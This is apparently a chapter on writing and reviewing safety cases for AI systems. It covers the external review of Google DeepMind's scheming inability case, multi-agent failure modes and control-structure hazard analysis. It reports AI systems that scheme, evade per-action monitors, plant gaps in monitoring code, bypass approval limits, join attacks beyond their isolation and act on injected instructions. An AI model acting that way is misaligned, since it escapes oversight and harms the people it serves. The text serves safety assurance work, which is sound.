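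A safeguard such as the AI monitor is inside the boundary if it is part of the specified system, and the author must then give reasons to believe that it works. An author who merely assumes that it works has moved it outside the boundary. This makes little difference in Buhl and colleagues' sketch, because they argue that the model lacks dangerous skills, which remains true if the monitor fails. But a safety case in the same format for a model with dangerous skills could leave its most important claim, that the safeguards work, unsupported.

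The sketch doesn't specify a scaffold, so its margin for future improvements has to cover whatever scaffolds people build, and its evidence includes a forecast of those improvements. This is a reasonable way to handle a part of the system that the developer will never see. The case then depends on the forecast, but a reviewer at least knows what to check and when the developer has to write a new case.

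An earlier framework, *Safety Cases: How to Justify the Safety of Advanced AI Systems* (2024), by Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, defines a safety case as an explanation of why using a system in a particular setting will probably not do serious damage. They tie the argument to a limited "deployment window", so it covers a specific period as well as a specific environment. They are concerned with catastrophes, which they define as billions of dollars in damage or thousands of deaths. Feakins and colleagues report that two international surveys of AI safety, the International AI Safety Report and the Singapore Consensus, both draw on this framework to define safety cases.

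These details are easy to lose further down an argument. The *Safety case template for frontier AI* by Goemans and colleagues (2024) argues that a model is unable to do serious harm by hacking. Feakins and colleagues quote one of its claims, "This AI System poses no risk of novel Cyberattack". As worded, the claim could be about the weights, a chat service, or an agent with a debugger and a budget of 50 million tokens. A tester would have to go back to the definition of "this AI System" before choosing a test, and the claim might hold for one of the three but not another.

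### Google DeepMind's argument

Google DeepMind's scheming case, published by Phuong and colleagues in 2025, is the most instructive one because it concerns a real model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, and outsiders have checked every step. Its top claim, about "AI model X in deployment Y", is that the model "could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned", meaning even if it had aims that its developer did not intend.

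The argument's first premise is that a misaligned model would need two abilities to cause severe harm: stealth as good as that of the best humans, and basic situational awareness, which means knowing enough about itself and its surroundings to make use of the knowledge. The second is that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these abilities, because it did badly on tasks that stand in for real scheming. If both premises hold, Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm even if it were misaligned.

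Phuong and colleagues justify the high bar for stealth by comparing the AI to employees. They reason that ordinary oversight has stopped all but the most skilled people from sabotaging the company, so an AI under similar oversight would need the same skill to succeed.

### How the review worked

The six reviewers each spent about a day a week on the case for three months, or roughly four person-months in total. They followed Assurance 2.0, a method of building and challenging safety cases that aims to leave no credible doubt that could change the conclusion. Each reviewer first read the case alone and wrote down their doubts. The team then examined the case's scope, worked out ways the model could cause harm, and weighed the evidence. Two reviewers checked each step of the argument and criticised each other's work. The team also wrote three counter-cases, structured arguments that the published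 evidence does not justify the conclusion.

Google DeepMind clarified the top claim of its safety case before the external review began and could comment on a draft of the review near the end. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* praises the company for publishing the argument and its tests, which the review depended on, and describes the case as more explicit than most public justifications for releasing a frontier model.

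### Eleven parts, of which the tests covered one

The reviewers looked for a system model, a description of the system's parts and how they interact, and found none in the published case. Besides the two ambiguities described earlier, about what "AI model" includes and how far "internal deployment" extends, they noted that Phuong and colleagues had not specified how much the model could do without human approval, which internal systems and code it could reach, how many copies would run, or what would happen when the company updated the model.

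The team therefore built its own system model with eleven parts. Two are people: a developer who sets the task and a reviewer who approves the result. Another is the language model, and three more prepare its work, which are the scaffold, the memory and the software that assembles prompts. The other five are access control, a gateway to tools, safety monitors, logs and incident response. According to the reviewers, Google DeepMind's tests covered only the language model.

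That is slightly overstated. The reviewers also say the awareness tasks mostly involved an agent on a Linux machine with access to configuration files and sometimes its own code, so the tests did include some scaffold. But that scaffold was not obviously like the ones Google's staff would use, and the published case contains no argument that it was.

### What the surroundings can supply

The missing system model affects whether the first step of the argument is true, because the deployed agent could have situational awareness that the bare model lacked. A language model tested alone has to infer where it is and what it can reach. In a company, the system prompt may include this information, a search may return a description of the network, and a memory file may preserve what the agent found in earlier sessions.

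A model's stealth can also come from its surroundings. A scaffold lets an agent chain many small actions, such as reading a file, calling a service and changing a setting. If a monitor checks each action separately and each looks harmless, the agent needs little skill to hide the overall effect. The reviewers concluded that a model may need less ability to cause harm than Phuong and colleagues assumed.

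Some routes to severe harm may require neither ability. In July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows systems, though nobody had concealed anything. The reviewers imagined a similar accident at Google, in which an engineer lets a coding agent change the settings of a live service. A colleague approves the change because the automated checks pass, and the service later fails under a normal load, disrupting payment processors and hospitals. In another scenario, a researcher tests an agent in a sandbox that has a privileged account and unrestricted internet access, and the agent copies credentials to an outside machine.

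The reviewers rated these scenarios as moderately plausible, but the ratings are informed guesses because the reviewers had no inside knowledge of Google's controls. The scenarios still show that the top claim is wider than the argument for it. Phuong and colleagues mostly discuss severe harm through scheming, but the top claim covers any severe harm that a misaligned model might cause. The reviewers understood the wider wording to be deliberate, because Google DeepMind assumed that oversight would prevent severe harm whether the model schemed or not. The reviewers recommended either narrowing the claim or adding arguments for the other routes to severe harm.

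The test results also support a claim about the model better than a claim about the deployment. Nine of the eleven awareness tasks depended on the model noticing that it had to change a configuration file. Most of the tasks took place in a single session, so they could not detect awareness that builds up in memory. The reviewers thought only two of the five stealth tests provided meaningful support. They judged the results moderate evidence that Gemini 2.5 Pro does not reliably show these abilities on the tasks, and weak evidence that it lacks them where they matter in deployment.

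### Four months

Phuong and colleagues expected their conclusion to hold for immediate successors of the tested models within four months. The reviewers objected that this limit was informal and that no measurable condition would end the case early. They added that Google DeepMind was working to improve some of the abilities that the model must lack for the case to hold. Planning, creativity and an understanding of other people's beliefs make a product more useful, but they can also help with deception. Buhl and colleagues' sketch handles this better because the developer can use its margin to judge how much improvement is too much.

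A safety case that covers a fixed period can also miss slow harms. The reviewers considered a misaligned model that helps to write the company's monitoring software and leaves a small gap in it. Months or years later, a more capable model finds the gap and uses it. By then the first model's safety case has expired, and the second model's case may treat the monitoring software as a trusted part of its environment. Neither case would then cover the harm, even though both models belong to the same company. The reviewers thought this scenario had low to moderate plausibility but would become more likely as AI writes more of the code.

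### An inability claim that depends on oversight

On first reading, some reviewers were unsure whether the case was an inability argument or a control argument, which is an argument that measures around the model would stop it from causing harm. Barrett and colleagues returned to the question in August 2026, when they tried to use the case for the imaginary firm RobotCorp. They argued that it was a control case, although Google DeepMind had called it an inability case.

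The first step of the argument requires the model's stealth to be below the threshold at which it could cause severe harm under the oversight in place. Google DeepMind's tests were meant to measure the model's stealth, which depends on the model. But the threshold depends on who reviews the model's work, what the monitors catch and how quickly somebody can shut the model down. If an operator removes the reviewers, the threshold falls, and a model that was not stealthy enough to cause severe harm may then be stealthy enough, even though its weights have not changed.

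A pure inability claim would have to hold with no oversight. Barrett and colleagues say such a claim would be very useful to customers, but they doubt that developers can make it for the most capable models much longer. RobotCorp's team withdrew the premise that oversight of AI agents matches oversight of people. It based its argument mainly on controls and planned to delete the inherited inability branch.

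Even inside Google, the value of *s** was uncertain. The April reviewers found no operational details of the oversight in the published case, such as who could block an action or how long that would take. The only support for the oversight's effectiveness was a short comparison with human employees. In one Google DeepMind test, models swayed people's decisions 35% to 56% of the time without being caught, which is a reason to doubt a safeguard that relies partly on human decisions.

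The two steps therefore assure different systems. The first covers a model surrounded by the company's staff and controls, while the second covers something close to the bare model. Both steps could be true of the same deployment, but only if the author describes that deployment and tests the model with the memory, tools and permissions it would have there. Barrett and colleagues suggest asking whether any safety case becomes coherent only by narrowing the system boundary. Here, the narrower boundary makes the second step much easier to support.

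### The objection from safety engineering

Feakins and colleagues, who work on safety assurance at the University of York, object to the sketches more generally. Authors often justify safety cases for AI by citing the record of safety cases in aviation, nuclear power and other industries. Feakins and colleagues argue that this record gives authors no support unless they also adopt those industries' methods.

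Some critics mainly object that published safety case sketches concentrate on whether a finished model is safe to release and neglect how the developer built it. They draw a comparison with aircraft engines, where manufacturers test how a bird strike affects an engine, but the safety argument also rests on years of design decisions intended to prevent harm. A frontier developer who tests only the finished model can argue only that the testers found nothing wrong, which is a weaker argument.

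A safety case whose boundary starts at release treats earlier decisions about training data, architecture and fine-tuning as background. Those decisions may provide some of the best evidence, as the work on filtering dangerous knowledge out of training data showed. Feakins and colleagues also object to separate cases for separate stages, such as the "pretraining safety case" that Hilton and colleagues proposed in 2025, because the stages affect one another.

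Another objection concerns the focus on catastrophes. Feakins and colleagues ask whether giving a model the wrong goal becomes a hazard only when it could cost billions of dollars. They give the example of sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear, which could cause psychological harm without reaching that level. An author may reasonably limit a case to the worst losses, and Leveson and Thomas allow analysts to exclude some losses if they record the decision. The reader should then be able to find out who is dealing with the losses left out.

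Feakins and colleagues also find that Goemans and colleagues' claim about novel cyberattacks rests directly on evidence, with no argument for why that evidence is sufficient. Barrett's reviewers found the same gap in Google DeepMind's case.

### Their own example

Feakins and colleagues sketched an alternative safety argument with the top goal "Frontier AI System does not lead to catastrophic impact". They divided the argument between two hazardous events. One is deceptive alignment, in which a model appears to share its developers' aims while pursuing others. The other is help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. For each event, they set out controls during development, at deployment and afterwards.

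The sketches explain the reasoning about weapons in stages. The training data is too large for a developer to remove every dangerous fact, so the developer trains the model on human feedback to refuse harmful requests. Some harmful requests will still get through, so the developer adds deliberative alignment, which trains the model to reason about safety rules before it answers. A named person then decides whether to accept the remaining risk, along with side effects such as the extra sycophancy that training on human feedback can cause. A reviewer can see the purpose of each measure and who accepted the remaining risk.

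The example by Feakins and colleagues covers more of the system's life than the sketches they criticise, but it does not define the system any better. Its top goal does not specify a model version, scaffold or deployment. The evidence comes from published AI safety research, including work by different companies on different models, so it does not describe any single deployable system. The example is better guidance on when to collect evidence than on what the evidence should be about, though Feakins and colleagues present it as a basic illustration and plan to develop it.

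### How far the template defence goes

The sketches are research templates, and nobody meant them to justify a release. Many of the titles make this plain, including the template by Goemans and colleagues, *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (Balesni and colleagues, 2024) and *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025). Buhl and colleagues also offered their 2024 sketch only as an illustration. Because the models in these sketches are hypothetical, it would be unfair to criticise the sketches for not giving a version number.

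The defence is harder to apply to Google DeepMind's case, because the evidence is about particular models and the model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro, the company's public summary of the model, cites the case. The case does use the placeholders "Model X" and "deployment Y", like a template, and the company's safety framework describes its approach to misalignment as exploratory. The reviewers could not tell whether the case had played a part in the decision to deploy. They applied the standard for a deployment decision, which is stricter than the standard for a research paper, and said that the gaps they found reflected the state of the field, not just Google DeepMind's work.

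They recommended that developers state whether a published case is a justification for deployment, a sketch of a method or exploratory research. Such a label would have settled much of the dispute over how to judge this case.

Even a safety case written as a template affects what later authors think to include. Someone filling in "model X" and "deployment Y" may write a product name and "internal use" and think they are done. If the template had separate blanks for the scaffold, memory, tools, permissions and the people who can stop the model, a missing detail would be easy to notice. The reviewers had to work out for themselves which of these details were missing before they could judge whether the tests were relevant.

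## Systems built from several models, agents and outside services

Many AI products contain several models and have some parts run by other companies. The safety case for such a product has to account for every part and connection, including the parts its writer cannot examine. Zaharia, Khattab and colleagues (2024) named these products compound AI systems in *The shift from models to compound AI systems*, an article carried by the website AIhub. They defined one as a system that tackles tasks with several interacting components, such as repeated calls to models, retrievers (programs that look up documents) or external tools. They were writing about performance, and observed that more and more of the best results came from compound systems even though models kept improving.

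### The parts of a claims system

A hypothetical travel insurer settles claims with a compound system. A router, usually a small model, reads each claim and selects where to send it. One worker model extracts dates and amounts from receipts, and another compares the claim with the policy, using clauses that a retrieval program finds. A checking model reviews the proposed payment before a bank's payment tool sends the money. The system also queries the airline's own agent to find out whether the flight was cancelled. All the parts exchange requests and replies through a common protocol (a shared message format).

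| Part | What the insurer can inspect | Can it fix the version? | Can it replace the part? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Router, a published model on the insurer's computers | Weights, prompt and logs | Yes | Yes, after new tests |
| Workers and checking model, all one hosted model with different prompts | Prompts and answers, but not weights | Only while the developer offers that version | Yes, after new tests |
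| Retrieval program and policy documents | Everything | Yes, by keeping a dated copy | Yes |
| Bank's payment tool | Requests and receipts | No | Slowly, with a new contract |
| Airline's agent | Messages only | No | No, because only the airline can confirm its own cancellations |

A common protocol makes it easy to connect a part, but it guarantees little about what the part does. It can require the airline's reply to include a field called "cancelled", but the airline may not count a flight that left the next morning as cancelled. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) call this semantic divergence in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* and warn that it produces no visible error, because each agent acts correctly according to its own interpretation. If the protocol also lets an agent connect to new services while working, the table can be out of date within minutes.

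Reid and colleagues at the Gradient Institute, an Australian research body, sort systems by who governs the agents. Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources released their report as the first publication of the Australian AI Safety Institute. One organisation may govern all the agents, several organisations may accept common rules, or the agents may interact on the open internet with no shared rules. An organisation can misjudge which situation it is in. For example, even if an insurer changes nothing, its system will interact with an agent the insurer does not govern when a customer files a claim through a personal AI agent.

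Reid and colleagues treat an agent that uses a vendor-hosted model as a single agent that the vendor and its customer deploy jointly. This is sensible for deciding who governs the agent, but it doesn't give the customer any of the vendor's evidence. Even if the insurer draws the boundary around the whole agent, it still has to make assumptions about the hosted model's weights.

### Why safe parts can make an unsafe whole

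*Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, an earlier Gradient Institute report by Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025), covers the easiest of these situations, in which one organisation controls every agent. It argues that even then, a collection of safe agents is not necessarily safe. In one of its invented examples, a retailer has an agent that keeps products in stock and another that limits the money tied up in stock. The second agent starts to require the finance director's approval for orders over $10,000, and the first responds by splitting its orders into purchases of $9,999. Both agents are pursuing the goals they were given and might do well in separate tests, but together they let large orders bypass the director's approval.

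The 2025 report calls this mixed motive dynamics. Three other failure modes in the report concern what agents pass to one another. In a cascading reliability failure, a forecasting agent misreads 10,500 units on a chart as 105,000. Other agents then order materials, rearrange the factory and book lorries, which would all be correct if the forecast were accurate. In a communication failure, an agent that manages a power grid reports that a substation is "stable", meaning out of immediate danger. A publicity agent takes this to mean "repaired" and invites residents to use power normally, which overloads the substation. In the third, deficient theory of mind, an agent makes a wrong assumption about what another knows or will do. For example, one agent orders extra games consoles to meet a surge in demand, expecting the price to stay the same, while another responds to the surge by raising the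 price by 250%.

These are illustrations, but experiments suggest such failures are common. Reid and colleagues cite a study by Cemri and colleagues in which roughly one in three failures of multi-agent systems came from poor coordination between agents. In another study they cite, by Barrak, work passed from a planner to an executor and then to a critic. A flawed initial plan was the best predictor of failure, and the later agents corrected only a small fraction of the errors they received. An author therefore can't assume that a later stage will catch an earlier mistake.

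The usual remedy for poor communication is a structured handoff, a form with fixed fields in place of free text. If the field for the departure airport is empty, a booking agent has to ask instead of guessing. A form would not have caught the misread chart, because 105,000 is a valid number. Catching that error requires a check against something outside the chain, such as last year's sales or the factory's capacity.

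Hammond and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, divide failures by the agents' incentives. Miscoordination is a failure between agents with the same goal, conflict arises from different goals, and collusion is cooperation that harms somebody else. They add seven risk factors:

- unequal information between agents
- network effects, through which a failure spreads
- selection pressures that favour harmful behaviour
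- destabilising feedback
- difficulty in making trustworthy commitments
- emergent agency, where a group behaves like an agent with aims that none of its members has
- security weaknesses that exist only when agents interact.

Collusion is the easiest of these to miss in a safety case, because the organisation writing the case may benefit from it. In the German petrol market, one of Hammond and colleagues' case studies, margins rose by roughly 36% in areas with two or three competitors after stations adopted pricing algorithms, according to Reid and colleagues, although the algorithms had no explicit way to communicate. These algorithms were not language models, but a petrol station that wrote a safety case for its own algorithm would have found nothing wrong, because drivers bore the cost.

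Jones and colleagues (2024) argue that people can combine several models to do harm even when each model is safe by itself.

### Three checks with the same blind spot

An author may add checks because parts can fail. Suppose the insurer runs three checking models in a row, each of which misses 10% of fraudulent claims and can stop a payment on its own. If their misses are independent, the three together miss 0.1% of fraudulent claims (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1). If all three miss the same claims, they still miss 10%, because the second and third models catch no fraud that the first missed.

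Copies of one model are likely to be somewhere in between. Suppose that 1% of fraudulent claims are in a blind spot where every copy fails, and that the copies fail independently on the rest. To miss 10% overall, each copy must miss about 9.1% of the other claims. The three together then miss

0.01 + 0.99 × 0.091³ ≈ 1.07%,

which is more than ten times the figure for independent checks. A fourth copy reduces it only to about 1.01%, because no number of copies can get below the 1% in the blind spot.

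Replacing one copy with a different kind of check helps much more. For example, an ordinary program could compare each receipt with the airline's records. If the program misses 10%, the same as each copy, but its misses are unrelated to theirs, it and the two remaining copies together miss about 0.18%, much less than four copies of the model.

In their 2025 report, Reid and colleagues call blind spots like these "monoculture collapse". In their example, a bank's five fraud-detection agents are all versions of one base model and all miss the same new scheme. The bank takes the agents' agreement as a sign of high confidence. Buying models from different companies may not solve the problem, because developers use similar designs, overlapping training text and similar training methods.

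Some evidence for this comes from a comparison of more than 350 models by Kim and colleagues, cited by Reid and colleagues. When two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. This figure can't be used in the calculation above because it isn't the rate at which both models fail. Some agreement would also occur by chance if the questions offered few answers. But the result is a warning for any system that takes a majority vote. Land's puzzle-solving system had the same difficulty when most of its candidate answers shared a mistake.

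Checks that start out independent can also influence one another. The 2025 report describes conformity bias, in which agents that see each other's answers agree with the group, even if none of them was confident at first. Hiding the answers until every agent has committed to one removes this influence, but the agents can still all miss the same problem.

Agents built on different models can still reach a false consensus. AI Village is a public experiment in which agents from several companies work together with shared files and a group chat. Reid and colleagues describe how, in 2025, OpenAI's o3 invented a list of 93 contacts. One of Anthropic's Claude models created an empty file named after the list, and other agents treated the file as proof that the list existed. Four agents spent four days looking for it, although people repeatedly told them that it did not exist. The error spread through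 the shared file system without anyone sending a message, so a safety case for such a group has to treat shared storage as part of the system.

An author who relies on several checks should therefore run them all on the same cases and count how often they all fail together. To be about 95% confident that the joint miss rate is below 0.1%, the insurer would need to run the checks on roughly 3,000 known frauds without a joint miss (0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). Even that result would not cover a new kind of fraud designed to exploit the blind spot.

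### Testing the whole system

If testing the parts separately is not enough, an alternative is to test the assembled system. Reid and colleagues recommend doing this in a closed environment, with the agents configured as they will be in service, and running the test long enough for errors to spread. Testers should corrupt a message, delay a reply or remove an agent, and see whether the system contains the fault or makes it worse. For the factory example, the 2025 report suggests feeding in the false figure of 105,000 and measuring how much money the other agents commit because of it. Testers would also measure how long a manager takes to trace the problem to that figure.

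The amount of testing needed grows quickly with the number of parts. If each of six parts has three versions in use, there are 729 possible combinations (3⁶), and each needs repeated runs because the results vary by chance. Nobody will test them all, so the author has to choose which combinations to permit in the safety case and prevent the operator from using the others.

Testers can also have difficulty deciding which system to assemble. Reid and colleagues point out that agents and links may change during deployment and that agents adapt to one another. They consider the gap between simplified tests and real use wide. When other companies' agents are involved, they prefer joint tests, in which all participants bring their agents to a shared environment. An insurer that cannot arrange this could test against imitation airline agents, but the results would depend on its guesses about how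 airlines build theirs.

### Two assumptions that failed in 2026

The boundary assumption that each run was a separate system failed in the attack on Hugging Face, even though one company, OpenAI, ran all the agents. The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another, but METR found in its August 2026 investigation that about 700 of roughly 1,200 had joined the attack.

The assumption determines what a test result means. Suppose earlier tests had shown that one run in 1,000 tries to attack an outside company. An author would expect one or two attempts in 1,200 independent runs. But if the runs can communicate, a method that one of them discovers becomes available to all, and the rate for a single run no longer predicts what the group will do. The safety case then has to cover all 1,200 runs together with the package manager that connected them, because even a complete list of the agents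 would omit that connection.

In the other event, models from several developers reached real companies through misconfigured environments during tests involving Irregular, a security contractor that helps developers test their models. The failed assumption was that the test environment was closed, so anything a model attacked would be a mock-up.

An assumption like this can easily go unchecked when two organisations are involved. A developer's safety case may treat isolation as the contractor's responsibility, when the contractor may have been asked only for test results. A single setup mistake can also affect several developers at once if they all rely on the same contractor's environments, even though their safety cases were written separately and look independent.

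A simple precaution is to try to reach a known outside address from within the environment before every test, and to cancel the test if the attempt succeeds. This check covers only the routes somebody thought to try, so people still have to try to break the isolation and to monitor it during the tests.

### What to do about outside services

Most compound systems depend on at least one service that the safety case author cannot inspect. The first precaution is an inventory of components. It should list each model, version, prompt, tool and data store, the connections between them, the permissions for each connection, and the person responsible at each end. It should also name the base model behind every check, so that readers can see which checks may miss the same problems.

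One form of inventory is the AI bill of materials. Ziosi and colleagues cite a 2025 proposal for one by Germany's and Italy's cybersecurity agencies. An inventory takes staff time, mostly to keep it current, and is never quite complete. The insurer can record that it uses the airline's agent but may not know which model that agent uses or when the airline changes it. If the insurer's own agents can connect to new tools while they work, the insurer has to forbid new connections or have software record each one.

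Version pinning means fixing a component at the version the author tested. This keeps the evidence relevant, but the system misses later improvements and security fixes. When the insurer updates a component, it has to test more than the new part. Reid and colleagues warned in 2025 that a new model version can change how the whole system behaves, because the other agents' strategies may no longer work with it.

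Some services can't be pinned to one version because their content changes constantly. For example, the 2026 report describes Moltbook, a social platform for AI agents, where a security flaw allowed people to edit existing posts without logging in. A company could check a post for malicious instructions, and an hour later its agent could read a different text. The company could keep a copy of the version it checked, but the copy would soon be useless to an agent whose job was to follow the news.

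The author can also ask the supplier for evidence, such as test results, incident reports and notice of changes. This is often the only way to learn about a part the author cannot inspect, and a good component case would supply much of what the author needs. But the evidence covers only the configuration that the supplier tested, and the supplier has to spend time preparing it and may have to reveal commercial secrets. A bank with thousands of business customers has little reason to do this for one small insurer, so regulators or large buyers may have to ask on behalf of many customers.

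If the evidence does not arrive, the author can treat the service as hostile and assume that any reply may be false or contain instructions meant to take over the agent that reads it. Reid and colleagues suggest letting agents connect only to approved services, and using a model that can't take actions to rephrase outside text before other agents see it. The insurer would also limit payments made without human approval, because it can't reverse a payment by itself once the money has gone to another organisation.

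Engineers applied the same worst-case reasoning to the wind around the nuclear plant. Here, it means the safety claim no longer depends on the supplier's good behaviour. But it can take a lot of staff time. If the insurer handles 2,000 claims a day and 5% are above the limit, staff have to review 100. At six minutes each, that takes ten hours. Lowering the limit so that 20% need approval raises this to 40 hours a day, or five people working full-time. If a tired reviewer approved everything, the reviews would still take up staff time but provide little protection.

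Outgoing data needs the same treatment, since a hostile service could keep or misuse whatever it receives. The insurer can replace a passenger's name with a code in most of its messages. But an airline can't confirm a booking without some way to identify it, so the insurer has to trust the airline with that information or stop using the service.

The hostile assumption works better when the author can check a reply or limit the damage from a false one. The insurer can do both by comparing the airline's answer with public flight records and capping the payment. This is harder for a hospital that asks an outside service to calculate drug doses. If its pharmacists recalculate every dose, the service saves them no work. If they don't, the hospital is trusting a part it has not assured, and its safety case needs evidence from the supplier.

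## Users, operators and the developer's organisation as part of the system

If a hospital's pharmacists recalculate every drug dose that an outside software service suggests, patients' safety depends on the software, the pharmacists and whoever decides how many pharmacists to employ. Nancy Leveson and other system safety engineers hold more generally that safety is a property of people, rules and technology working together, so examining the technology alone cannot establish it.

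*System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) applies Leveson's work to AI, as does his later *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*. One of his cases is the self-driving Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018. The test driver, whose job was to take over in an emergency, had been looking at her phone, and most press coverage focused on her. American accident investigators identified her role as the probable cause, but they also blamed Uber for inadequate risk assessment, ineffective oversight of its drivers, and failing to adequately address the complacency that sets in when a machine usually does the job. If a safety case for that car had assumed an attentive driver, all three of Uber's failings would have been outside its boundary.

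### Controllers and what they believe

Leveson's main tool for analysing such systems is the control structure, a diagram of who can change what. A controller is any person, team, organisation or program that directs something else. It does so through control actions, such as an order, a rule or a shutdown, and receives feedback on the results. It has a process model, its representation of the thing it controls.

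Dobbe lists four conditions for control. The controller needs a goal that includes the safety constraints, a way to affect the process, a way to observe it, and an adequate model of it. Leveson finds that accidents often happen when the controller's model doesn't match the process. The controller may then do something unsafe, fail to act, act at the wrong time, or stop too soon or too late.

In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, the authorities used a risk classification system and wrongly accused more than 26,000 families of fraud. Some families lost their homes. The officials could act on a family, but Dobbe argues that their understanding of the process left out how a false accusation would affect that family. If they had included this, they would have seen the need for a constraint against unjustified accusations and a proper way to appeal.

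The table outlines a control structure for a hypothetical housing association that uses an agent built on a hosted model to answer tenants and book repairs.

| Controller | What it directs, and how | Feedback it needs | A mistaken belief that could cause harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator | The developer, through reporting duties and fines | Incident reports | The developer hears about every serious incident |
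| Developer's management | Its own teams, through budgets and release dates | Test results and staff concerns | The safety team is free to delay a launch |
| Developer's safety and engineering teams | The served model, through training, safeguards and updates | Logs and customer complaints | Nobody uses the model for emergencies |
| Association's managers | Staff and agent, through workloads and permissions | Repair records | Staff read every draft carefully |
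| Repairs staff | The agent, by approving or correcting its bookings | Drafts and tenants' calls | The agent marks urgent cases |
| Agent | Repair visits, by booking them | Tenants' messages | "A funny smell" means the drains |
| Tenant (the user) | The agent, by describing the problem | The agent's reply | A person has read the message |

Suppose a tenant reports a funny smell near the boiler. The agent books a visit for the following week, and a member of staff with 200 drafts to review approves it. The tenant thinks a person has judged the smell harmless, so they don't call the gas emergency line. A better model might have recognised a possible gas leak. The association could also have prevented an accident by giving staff fewer drafts, and the developer could have done so by having the agent include the emergency number in any reply about a boiler.

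A safety case's author can draw the whole control structure before deciding where the boundary goes. The author then has to state the assumption behind each control action or piece of feedback that crosses the boundary. If the developer's case ends at the served model, for example, the developer has to assume something about how carefully the association's staff read the drafts. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* recommends that reviewers obtain a model of the system's environment and gives a control structure as an example.

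### The BIG argument

A control structure identifies the people who matter, but a safety case still has to combine claims about them with claims about the model. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to do this. BIG stands for balanced, integrated and grounded.

A balanced argument weighs safety against other values, such as privacy and fairness, and justifies the trade-offs to the people affected. For example, a robot that helps disabled people to dress has to monitor them while they are undressed to keep them safe, which reduces their privacy. An argument is integrated if the reader can trace how its technical, social and ethical claims depend on one another. It is grounded if it links evidence specific to AI, such as the quality of training data, to established safety practice, such as hazard analysis.

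The top level of the BIG argument is an ethical claim that the benefits, remaining risks and limits on people's autonomy are shared fairly among everyone affected. One or more system arguments support it. Each is an argument that a whole system, including human oversight, stays safe both within and outside its intended operating conditions. Arguments about the individual models support the system arguments. For a model with one purpose, the model argument follows AMLAS, and the model's requirements are derived from the system's. For a general-purpose model, the argument is that each dangerous capability is either absent or under control. If a company has adapted a general-purpose model for one task, the two kinds of model argument can be linked.

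Habli and colleagues use different examples at different levels of their argument, and no single example covers all of it. The most complete is a machine-learning system that recommends treatment for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. A sudden change in the dose of a vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure, can seriously harm a patient. Clinicians had made large changes between consecutive doses in 3% of cases, but the system recommended them in 35%. The developers then retrained the system with a penalty for large changes and with information about the relative change in dose. The retrained system recommended large changes in 8% of the same cases.

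This shows how a hazard known to doctors can become a requirement for training a model. But 8% is still more than twice the clinicians' rate, so a hospital might also have to argue that a doctor would notice an unsafe recommendation. That argument needs evidence of how staff actually work, which can differ from the official procedure. In intensive care, for example, the procedure requires a written prescription before a nurse gives a drug, but in an emergency nurses sometimes give the drug first and get the prescription afterwards. Software that enforced the written rule could delay urgent treatment.

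The argument is least developed for general-purpose models. Habli and colleagues' example at that level is a set of tests of Claude 3.5 Sonnet by British and American government institutes, but they do not connect the results to any particular deployment. They say case studies are urgently needed. They also advise developers to establish with high confidence that a model does not hide its behaviour during tests, and to judge safety only once somebody has defined the deployment. This advice is sensible, but it does not cover how an integrator should use the developer's evidence in its own safety case.

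### Harms that model tests miss

*Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (Weidinger et al., 2023) divides the evidence into three layers. Capability evaluation tests the technical parts in isolation. Human interaction evaluation examines what happens when people use the system, and systemic impact evaluation examines its effects on society, the economy and the environment. Assessing misinformation requires all three, because a capability test can measure how often a model gets facts wrong but not whether readers believe the errors or what effect widespread belief in them has on society.

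To see what the second layer adds, suppose two clinics use the same model to summarise patient records, and 2% of its summaries contain a serious error. Doctors at the first clinic catch 90% of these errors, but doctors at the second catch only half because their software hides the original notes. Serious errors therefore remain in 0.2% of summaries at the first clinic and 1% at the second. A capability test would miss this fivefold difference because it measures only the model's 2% error rate.

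Some harms are too small to see in any one conversation. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025), which restates the framework, mentions political polarisation and changes in trust in public media. Suppose a chatbot's slant changes the vote of one user in 200, enough to move a party from 50% to 50.5%. A trial would need about 157,000 people in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting this at the usual significance level. If 20 million voters use the chatbot, the slant changes 100,000 votes.

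Google DeepMind (2023) reviewed the available safety evaluations of generative AI and found that 85.6% were about capability, 9.1% about human interaction and 5.3% about systemic impact, so few tests looked for harms like these. The proportions may have changed since, but a safety case author who wanted evidence about human interaction at that time would usually have had to collect it.

### The AI company as the system

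Other researchers have applied hazard analysis to the companies that build AI. Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024), in *From Silos to Systems*, adapted STPA, Leveson's method of hazard analysis, to the processes of developing and integrating an AI system. Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, used it to examine a published sketch of a safety case in which an AI company uses an agent of unknown trustworthiness for research on sensitive code. Mylius defined the system as the whole company, including the agent's users, human auditors and the team that maintains the safeguards, and placed only the internet outside it.

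After listing losses and hazards and drawing the control structure, Mylius asked how each control action could become unsafe. For example, the safeguards team, which can shut the agent down, might fail to do so during a theft of code, shut it down when no theft has occurred, act too late, or keep the agent offline too long. He then looked for causes. The team might act too late because the company wants to finish urgent research, or because security staff lack the authority to overrule research leaders, and a test of the agent would reveal neither cause.

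Mylius also explains how to turn the results into a safety case. The safety case writer starts with a claim that the company prevents each loss, then supports it with claims about hazards, control actions, the ways those actions could go wrong, and the causes. The evidence at the end of each branch shows that the company has dealt with the cause. If the company later changes who can order a shutdown, the writer can find every claim the change affects.

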